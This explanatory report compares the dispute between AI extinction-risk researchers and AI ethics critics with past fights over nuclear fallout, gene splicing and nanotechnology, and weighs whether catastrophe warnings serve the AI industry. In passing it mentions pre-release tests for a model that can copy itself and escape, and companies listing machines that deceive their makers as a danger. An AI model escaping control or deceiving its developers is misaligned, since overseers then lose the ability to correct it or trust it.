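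When Whittaker called the danger a "ghost story," she was in turn challenging the scientists' standing as experts with governments and the press. By June 2023 hundreds of scientists had signed the extinction statement, and officials were listening to them as experts. If the danger is a ghost story, nobody can be an expert on it, and Hinton's knowledge of neural networks gives him no special authority. Whittaker was running the messaging service Signal by then and had no research grant to defend, so simple self-interest is a less convincing explanation.

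Nelson was trying to expand what counted as AI safety. "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too," she wrote in *Science* in July 2023, referring to human rights, social justice and democracy. If officials accepted this, the people who studied those subjects could claim a role in any institution with "safety" in its name. In Gieryn's account, professionals who try to expand their authority usually heighten the contrast with their rivals, as Tyndall did with the clergy, but Nelson played it down. Her method was closer to that of the National Academy's panel, which blurred a boundary to get research money.

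Yudkowsky's answer to such proposals is the hardest to classify. He guessed that researchers on bias wanted to broaden every word for preventing extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts", but offered no evidence about their motives. He told Albergotti that biased loans and extinction were different risks and needed different names. His answer fits a defence of autonomy better than an attempt to keep rivals away from a title, because he did not call their subject fake. His community had chosen its own problems for twenty years with its own donors' money, and now that governments were paying, other people might redirect the work. His practical point, that different problems often need different specialists, is sensible whatever his opponents' motives were.

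### Why the quarrel sharpened when it did

In 2019 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, published an appeal to bridge "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI. This difference in timescale may explain why the camps could ignore each other at that time. The best-known forecast of 2020 put transformative AI about three decades away, so people working on it had little reason to compete with a campaign against current uses of face recognition. After the new language models arrived, many such forecasts shrank to less than ten years, as Häggström notes, and both camps now wanted governments to act immediately.

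Safety researchers also changed what they asked for. According to Häggström, they had long avoided talk of slowing AI down because they feared looking like Luddites, and this began to change only in 2022. When they started to call for pauses and laws, they joined policy debates that critics of the industry had been part of for years.

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 made politicians want advice quickly. In May 2023 alone, Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House, Altman testified to the Senate, and Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. Critics had access too. Joy Buolamwini was among the experts President Biden met in San Francisco that June, and the White House had published Nelson's Blueprint the previous autumn. But the critics had spent years getting discrimination onto the government's agenda, which probably made it more galling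 that company founders were setting the topic of an international summit within months.

A summit has limited places, so inviting one group can exclude another. Public attention may not be limited in the same way, which is a reason to test the distraction argument with evidence. The critics at least behaved as if they were losing. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He writes from the safety side, but there is an obvious reason for the imbalance: in 2023 the safety researchers already had the attention of prime ministers and did not need to silence the other side.

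Much of the quarrel took place on Twitter, where Bender answered the pause letter. Gebru was using "TESCREAL" there many months before the paper came out, as Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* recounts, so many people met the label without the argument for it. For a while, Andreessen proudly called himself a "TESCREAList" in his profile. Several of the two camps' best-known exchanges were only a sentence or two long, which left little room for points of agreement. Nobody has measured how much the platform worsened relations, and the camps also had real differences.

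## What do the fights over nuclear weapons, gene splicing and nanotechnology show?

People who build powerful technologies have warned about them before, and others have complained that they were warning about the wrong thing. Three disputes since 1945, over nuclear weapons, gene splicing and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), resemble the one over AI. In each, some people feared a catastrophe, some worried about more ordinary harm, and occasionally the same people feared both. The disputes differ in who gained the authority to define the risk and in what happened to the other concerns.

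### The bomb and the milk supply

The first people to warn about nuclear weapons also helped build them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. He and many others joined the American project because they feared Hitler would build one first, much as some founders of AI companies later said they had to act before somebody worse did. By May 1945 Germany had surrendered, and scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were asking what the bomb was now for.

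That June, James Franck, another physicist, and six colleagues sent the secretary of war what became known as the Franck Report. The report argued that the physics would not stay secret, that other countries could have bombs within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement. It called for the government to set off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island first, in front of observers from many countries. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender, but the petition apparently never reached him.

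Other insiders, four senior scientists including J. Robert Oppenheimer, disagreed. They advised the government in June that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb. They also said they had no special competence in the political and military problems it raised. Franck's committee thought scientists had to speak about those problems because hardly anybody else knew the bomb existed.

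In December 1945 some of the Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1947 they put a clock on its cover to show how close they thought humanity was to destruction. They and their allies also lobbied Congress to keep atomic energy out of military control. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs and also told the public whether testing them was safe. The commission remained the main authority on the risk for most of the next decade.

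In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Most people who feared the bomb had until then feared its use in war, but now peacetime tests were hurting people far from the explosion. Scientists also began to trace a less visible danger much farther away. Rain washed radioactive strontium-90 from the explosions onto grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so the children's bodies built it into their bones and teeth. It takes about 29 years for half of the strontium-90 to decay.

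The commission's officials compared the average dose with the natural radiation everybody receives and found it small. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, multiplied the small risk by the number of people exposed to it. If fallout gave each person a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer, nobody would notice the risk, but about 2,800 of the 2.8 billion people then alive would die. Pauling assumed that harm shrinks in proportion to the dose but never reaches zero. Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, objected that nobody had measured any harm at such low doses. He was right, but that was a poor reason to tell the public that the tests were harmless.

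Effective altruists later made a similar calculation to argue for work on AI, multiplying a small chance of extinction by a huge number of people. But if Pauling's estimate was right, some people were almost certain to die, whereas with a small chance of extinction, most likely nobody would.

In 1957 Pauling wrote a petition with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. It stated that every test damaged the health of people all over the world, and that an agreement to stop testing could be a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons and averting a war. More than 9,000 scientists had signed it by January 1958, when Pauling took it to the United Nations. Because the same explosions contaminated milk and improved the weapons, the signers could address both the harm to health and the danger of war by demanding an end to testing.

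Commoner also helped found a citizens' committee in St. Louis that took no position on the tests. He thought that scientists could measure strontium but had no special right to decide whether a better bomb was worth the exposure, so their job was to give other citizens the facts. From December 1958 the committee asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and it gave each child who contributed a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". It had collected about 320,000 teeth by 1970. Because baby teeth form before birth and in infancy, their strontium content showed how much the mother and baby had taken in during that period. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published the first results in *Science* in 1961, and later measurements found about fifty times as much strontium in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. The survey measured exposure but did not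 show that any particular child had fallen ill.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in the summer of 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. When President Kennedy asked the country to support the treaty, he spoke of the danger of war and also of children "with cancer in their bones". He said their number might seem statistically small, but that this was not a statistical issue. It is impossible to say how much the evidence of fallout in children's teeth influenced the agreement, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the year before and diplomats had already been negotiating for years.

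The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before. Fallout in milk declined, and the historian Paul Boyer later described how public interest in the arms race declined too. Many people had joined the campaign because of fallout and might never have joined one about war alone, so the treaty gave them less reason to stay.

### Biologists pause their own work

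In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young microbiologist, telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford about a planned experiment. Berg's student Janet Mertz had told a summer course about the plan, which was to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that such a bacterium might spread cancer. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg gave up that experiment, but within two years other researchers had found an easy way to cut and join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA or gene splicing.

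In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the danger. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), researchers everywhere complied.

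The public was already worried about something else, the prospect of scientists redesigning people. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces that debate back to around 1960, when the geneticist Hermann Muller was telling audiences how much society would gain from many copies of an Einstein or a Lincoln. In 1971 James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, told Congress that human cloning was too important to leave to scientists and doctors. Shortly before the meeting, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, asked Berg in a letter whether laboratories might be producing human life by 1980. Berg replied that he was sorry, but these matters were "not the subject of the conference".

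About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. David Baltimore, a virologist, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of biological warfare. He said that gene splicing was possibly the most potent technique for it, and that he and many others had long cared about the problem, but that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) shows that some participants wanted to deal with it. A working group had written that military use was perhaps the greatest danger of all and that a treaty should forbid it, but the organisers left this passage out of their draft statement. Baltimore explained that opinion was split, and that some people saw the matter as a philosophical question about the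 freedom of inquiry.

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War, objected to the arrangement. In their *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely by themselves, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Beckwith was himself an insider, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. Participants received the letter on the third day but never formally discussed it. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that most of them read it and threw it away. Nobody from the group attended. Jonathan King, who had signed the letter, said that inviting one left-winger among 150 people would have been a set-up.

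That evening several lawyers described what might happen if an experiment hurt somebody. One of them suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over research. Alexander Capron, who also spoke, remembers the lawyers warning that if scientists were not careful "there would be others who would step in", according to Michigan Public (2025). Fredrickson writes that the warnings united the scientists. The next morning they agreed that work should resume with safeguards, and only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement.

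The safeguards matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria or viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these safeguards into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

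### A mayor asks about the sewers

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The university advertised a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper, and described the project as renovating space for work on cells, tumours and viruses, without mentioning gene splicing. Some of its own biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard, who asked whether visitors might become infected. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

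Vellucci knew little about molecular biology but had fought Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. At the hearings he asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most crowded cities in the country. When a biochemist assured him that it was safe, he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, and asked about the sewers. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that these questions turned gene splicing into a city public health issue. This mattered legally because a Massachusetts city could forbid whatever it judged dangerous to its residents.

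The everyday worry came from people inside the laboratories as well as from the neighbours. That spring the MIT chapter of Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others. Along with biological hazards, it drew attention to poor training and a lack of occupational health services and clean places to eat. The group's complaint went well beyond laboratory hygiene, and in Science for the People's *Current Opinion* it called for a moratorium that would also cover private industry and research on biological warfare.

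The city council stopped the research for three months and appointed a board of residents that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board reported that decisions about risk did not belong to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It accepted research under the NIH guidelines but added health monitoring and other restrictions. The city's ordinance also banned P4 work. Baltimore complained to his university that the city had forbidden him to do research that the NIH allowed.

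The board, like the scientists at Asilomar, declined to consider the philosophical issues that genetic engineering raised, because they were outside its task. So a narrow agenda alone doesn't show that scientists are protecting themselves. The residents mainly changed how strict the rules were, who enforced them, and whose health they protected.

Biotechnology companies came to like the result. In 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge over towns with no rules because, in the words of an internal document, "the battle […] has been fought" there. Genetics Institute tried Somerville, next door, where 200 residents turned up to question its plans and the aldermen refused it a permit. It eventually settled in Cambridge too. Vellucci told its chief executive in private that he would "roast" him at the hearing but wanted the company in the city for the jobs and taxes. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston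 had rules. Biogen had to sterilise its waste and pay for inspections, which its neighbours had reason to want, so its support for regulation doesn't necessarily mean it had captured the regulator.

### Was the narrow agenda prudent or self-serving?

Berg and Maxine Singer, who had both organised Asilomar, defended its agenda twenty years later. They wrote that they had deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering because they had little time and the uses that raised ethical questions were speculative and a long way off. They also pointed out that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that officials had relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. The organiser of a 25th-anniversary meeting reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that attendees,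 many of them veterans of the original conference, thought that conference had succeeded *only* because it kept to safety.

Historians have been more critical of Asilomar. Brandt describes it as the point where a broad argument about what biology should do to human beings narrowed to one about laboratory accidents. Susan Wright, whose work Brandt and Cobb both draw on, argues that officials moved from preventing hazards to dismantling controls soon after 1975. Scheffler cites Herbert Gottweis's argument that the containment system let critics dispute technical details while molecular biologists stayed in charge.

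The organisers' good safety record is weaker support than it seems. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines and so had a stake in their reputation, insists that nobody should judge the conference by what happened afterwards. The participants did not know in 1975 that the bacteria would prove harmless. Given the information they had, it was sensible to pause and then adopt strict rules that they could loosen later.

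Berg and Singer's defence works for cloning, which was remote, but not for weapons. Baltimore himself thought the danger from weapons was serious, and the working group had already written the passage about a treaty, so including it would have taken little time. He also seems not to have known that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered new weapons, since an American arms-control official had to tell him afterwards. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American weapons programme, could have told the meeting about the convention, but Cobb found no sign that Berg had invited him. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with the new technique.

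A wish to stay free of outside control probably explains part of this, and that is one of the situations in which Gieryn expected boundary-work. Accounts of the lawyers' evening clearly show a fear of legislation. But a purely selfish group would be unlikely to have stopped its own most promising experiments before anybody threatened it.

### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher attached to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything by placing reactive molecules precisely. They might cure disease and make goods without pollution, but they might also copy themselves. Drexler calculated that if an assembler took a thousand seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after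 ten hours. In less than two days, if the raw materials lasted, they would outweigh the Earth. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes his warning that assemblers and "thinking machines" both threatened life on Earth.

The worry about a nanotechnology catastrophe came from Drexler, the field's leading enthusiast, as similar worries later did in AI. He wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he had feared the public would be too dazzled by the benefits to think about the risks.

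His idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because they could produce organisms or machines that copy themselves and keep spreading. Small groups, he warned, might be able to make one without rare materials or large factories. He wanted people to give up some lines of research. Joy was a computer industry insider, but he wasn't selling nanotechnology.

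The United States had just started its National Nanotechnology Initiative, and most of the chemists and companies it attracted were working on new materials, such as coatings and tiny carbon tubes. Richard Smalley, the best known of them, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, football-shaped molecules of carbon, and in 2000 had co-founded a company to make nanotubes. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction, but its "fingers" would be made of atoms too and would not all fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them.

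### Drexler and Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News*

Drexler answered with an open letter in April 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it that December with three further letters. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, build complicated molecules without them. He said an assembler would work similarly, positioning whole molecules rather than single atoms.

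Smalley replied that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his designs used no enzymes and were more like factories, with conveyors bringing molecules together so precisely that most unwanted reactions would never start. Smalley thought this was the basic mistake, because pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction unless many other atoms guide it, as they do in an enzyme. He told Drexler that he was living in "a pretend world". "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote, citing essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom had assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible.

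One of Smalley's premises, that enzymes need water to work, was wrong. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a partisan reply from the organisation Drexler had co-founded, points out that chemists had known since 1984 that some enzymes work without it. The New Atlantis noted in 2004 that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler, but he had not demonstrated that he was right, since he had calculations and no working machine.

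Both men also had interests to protect. Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of danger threatened public support for the field. According to Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think*, businesses feared that such talk would scare investors or lead to a moratorium, which the environmental organisation ETC Group had already demanded. Drexler wanted the government to pay for research into assemblers, and warned that neglecting it would amount to unilateral disarmament.

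Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, agree that Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to set the boundaries of nanotechnology in his own favour. But they argue that its editors also used the two men, turning a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed views that would attract readers. Kaplan and Radin call such publications "para-scientific" media because they stay close to scientific journals while also addressing a wider audience.

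The editors posed a stark question, whether assemblers are "physically possible", which left little room to ask which designs might work, how long they might take, or what the particles already on sale did to people's lungs. It also obscured how much Drexler and Smalley agreed on. Smalley wrote that Drexler's book had started him on nanotechnology, and both thought the field's benefits were almost limitless. The quarrel began before the magazine published their exchange. Smalley had attacked assemblers two years earlier, and Salon had sorted the field into two camps months before the exchange appeared. Organisers of AI debates have used the same format. At a June 2023 debate in which Melanie Mitchell and LeCun took part, the audience heard two sides argue over a motion and then voted.

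### Officials choose the particles

Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law to expand nanotechnology research. Congress had considered requesting a study of Drexler's molecular manufacturing, but in the final law it requested one on molecular self-assembly, which chemists were already using. Foresight Institute complained that the national initiative gave no money directly to molecular manufacturing and that none of the about two dozen talks at the initiative's 2003 conference covered it. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that self-copying machines were too remote to need regulation. They recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, because such small particles can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same material.

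Toxicologists could test whether nanoparticles were dangerous, but many nanotechnologists at first resisted the tests. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Smalley's own university, argued that nobody could honestly call the new materials safe without data. Critics told her that raising the question would endanger the field's funding. She and her colleagues won support partly by presenting safety as something chemists could design into a material, which made studying it a way to build a career. Research on nanoparticle toxicity thus gained its own laboratories and grants, while grey goo became a subject for novels again.

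Drexler helped to dispel the fear of grey goo, or runaway self-copying machines. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory whose parts cannot copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to build one whose parts could. He called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" from what people might deliberately do with the technology, such as making weapons. He added that runaway machines would still not break any law of physics.

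### Where AI differs

The table sets AI beside the three older cases.

| | Who raised the catastrophic worry | Who raised the everyday worry | Who came to define the risk | What dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Scientists who built the bomb | Pauling, Commoner and parents | A government agency, until independent scientists challenged it | The arms race, for much of the public |
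| Gene splicing | Biologists who used the technique | Laboratory workers and neighbours | Molecular biologists, and in Cambridge the city too | Weapons and the redesign of people |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler and Joy | Toxicologists and environmental groups | Chemists and funding agencies | Runaway machines |
| AI | Outside thinkers, then company founders | Scholars of technology and civil rights | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

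Of the three cases, nanotechnology differs most sharply from AI. Its leading scientist and its business lobby wanted the public to forget the catastrophe, while Altman and Hassabis signed a statement about extinction. The difference is probably due partly to what the companies were selling. A firm that made carbon tubes lost nothing by calling assemblers impossible. OpenAI and DeepMind had set out to build machines that match or surpass people, so executives who called such machines a fantasy would have been disparaging their own companies. Many of the founders had also believed in the danger before they had anything to sell. LeCun, who dismissed it while working for Meta, shows that a job in the industry did not determine what someone believed.

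The fight over fallout is the most hopeful precedent for people who want the two camps to cooperate, but it depended on a physical link that AI mostly lacks. The same explosions spread strontium and improved the weapons, whereas the software that accused Michigan's claimants of fraud had nothing to do with building a superintelligence. A limit on the size of new models is perhaps the nearest equivalent to a test ban, since Bender and colleagues had questioned the rush to larger models because of present harms. Supporters of a ban on atmospheric tests could also detect violations from another continent. By the time Franck's successors were campaigning, two destroyed cities had shown what the weapon could do, and the atomic scientists owned no shares in it.

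AI researchers have openly imitated Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and executives to the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 principles that covered automated decisions in court as well as existential risk. The agenda was broader than Berg had allowed, but the principles were not binding. In 1974 a few hundred laboratories used gene splicing or soon would, and many depended on grants from one agency, which could make safety a condition of funding. Commercial interest was small, though *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that two of the scientists involved, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, later secured the patents on the method. When the institute asked for a pause in 2023, the leading AI companies were spending billions of dollars to overtake one another, and none stopped. Biologists could also weaken a bacterium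 and test whether it survived outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent with a machine that might behave differently once it is released.

Fear of grey goo faded, which can encourage people who think fear of runaway AI will fade too. But Drexler withdrew his scenario because he had found a better design that did not need self-replicating machines, whereas respected AI researchers such as Hinton and Bengio have become more worried. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built an assembler, so Smalley's confidence that it was impossible has not yet harmed anyone. AI systems, meanwhile, have become far more capable than most experts expected when Smalley and Drexler were exchanging letters.

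## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the industry and distract from present harms?

Critics make two charges against AI executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology they warn about. They say the warnings serve the companies' interests, and that they distract people from harms already happening. The first charge needs evidence of why executives give these warnings and what they gain, while the second needs evidence of how the warnings affect other people's attention. Either charge could be true without the other, since even a sincere warning could draw attention away from present harms.

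### How a warning could pay

A company might gain in several ways by calling its technology dangerous. The warning advertises the product, since a machine that could overpower humanity could presumably also do ordinary office work. It can also lead to rules that only large firms can afford. A licence that costs $10 million would use up all the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales, but only 0.1% of the revenue of one with $10 billion. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. The warning can also deflect blame, because when people are discussing what a future machine may do, fewer of them ask who should pay for the harm current products have done.

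An article in The Wire asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggested that calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm they already cause. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender accused the companies of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to point regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They called the voluntary promises that executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 toothless.

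If the charge is right, we would expect executives to warn of catastrophe when they have something to sell or a law to influence. We would also expect them to welcome rules on AI systems that don't exist yet while resisting rules on the ones they sell. People who stand to lose by giving such warnings would rarely give them.

### Altman in Washington and OpenAI in Brussels

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, a senator asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape.

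Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules work like greenwashing and "keep out the little players". Altman had just said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that a law should leave room for start-ups and open-source projects. This only partly counters the charge, because a threshold that exempts small companies still hinders any that grows enough to compete with OpenAI. Altman also told the senators that having few companies at the leading edge had benefits, because governments would have fewer to watch.

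The hearing offers little support for the idea that Altman was using doom to advertise. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman accepted this, talked about employment, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". When Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was, Altman said only that the technology could "go quite wrong". If he had wanted to promote his product by stressing its dangers, he would probably have done so when Blumenthal first raised them. He also said that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which weakens the simplest version of the charge, that he stood to profit personally, though a chief executive can want a company to win for reasons other than money.

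*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed from official records that OpenAI had meanwhile been asking the European Union for lighter rules. The draft AI Act imposed strict duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classed as "high risk". In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials and said they were worried that this class would include general-purpose systems. That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The paper opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or pictures for human work. It also asked for exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

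The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large general models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safeguards but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal.

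OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels were consistent, although calling for regulation in one capital and weakening it in another looks like hypocrisy. Altman told the senators that licences were meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for "what these models are capable of today". In Brussels, OpenAI said that existing models did not need the strictest rules. A self-interested company would want heavy rules for products that are years away and light ones for those on sale, but so would a company that sincerely believed GPT-3 was fairly harmless and its successors might not be.

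Altman's later testimony fits neither explanation well. In May 2025, when the models were far more capable and the administration was hostile to regulation, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If he had sincerely believed in licences, he should have wanted them more by then, and if he had hoped to shut out rivals with them, he should have kept asking. His reversal is best explained by a company adjusting its requests to whoever holds power.

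### Seventy-five company documents

One executive's testimony is weak evidence of whether companies use talk of safety to shift blame. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish on their websites. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents, mostly blog posts and opinion pieces. They read these to see whom the companies present as responsible and whom they present as an authority.

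They found that the companies spread responsibility widely. The companies promised to test their models, asked users to report misuse and not to trust the output too much, and asked governments for guidance. But the documents seldom made clear who must answer for harm a model has caused. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible" and warned that burdensome rules could set back efforts to prevent catastrophe. Google advised governments to be slow to change liability law, since a bad framework might "place unfair blame", and cited the Asilomar conference as a model of how to govern a risky technology. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal effectively with its impact on society, which makes building the technology a qualification for governing it.

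These findings fit the complaint about blame, but they don't connect it closely to warnings of catastrophe. The companies listed dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to biological weapons and machines that deceive their makers, and they were as vague about accountability for the ordinary harms as for the extraordinary ones. Most firms would want light regulation and limited liability whether or not they believed in rogue machines, and De and colleagues did not compare the AI companies with, say, carmakers or drug companies. They also read only public texts and describe their method as interpretive, so the study is better evidence of how companies present themselves than of why they do so.

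### People who lost by warning

Many of the warnings came from people who had no AI products to sell. In 1960, before any of these companies existed, Norbert Wiener wrote about machines escaping human control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was worrying about this nearly a decade before DeepMind was founded.

Others gave up money or a job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he believed this would cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms in May, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not enforce them, so Kokotajlo kept his shares, which he couldn't have known would happen when he refused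 to sign.

That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff warn the public. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, and that many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. These dangers ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to loss of control and human extinction, so the letter included the concerns of both camps.

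People also gain by leaving AI companies, as critics can point out. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and could afford to retire when he left Google, and former insiders get book contracts, grants and audiences. Some join a competitor. These rewards don't help the industry, however, so they don't support the charge that warnings of catastrophe do.

The charge also applies poorly to campaigners who want the companies to stop. A week after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, Yudkowsky wrote in Time that a six-month pause was too short and that governments should shut down large training runs indefinitely. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When safety groups tried to put their warnings into law through California's SB 1047, most of the large developers opposed the bill.

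In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere campaigners and profiteers can support the same law. Baptists wanted alcohol shops closed on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because it gave them a day without competition. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, with safety researchers as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups and had his own reasons to prefer fewer rules. Still, his comparison is better than the cruder charge that the warnings are insincere, because it accepts that most of the people giving them mean them. If the comparison holds, the companies should quietly back the campaigners' laws. They did something like this when Altman asked for licences, but not when a bill came before the California legislature.

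### A lawsuit over slowing down

On September 18, 2026, four paying chatbot users brought the suspicion of self-interest into court by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They filed in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story carried in Fortune, describes what prompted the suit. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down and spend more effort on safety, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement among competitors that would give subscribers a worse product for their money.

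Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and had asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman welcomed a federal framework but thought the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy".

The plaintiffs are not accelerationists, people who want AI built faster with few restrictions. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that they object only to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to one company slowing down on its own.

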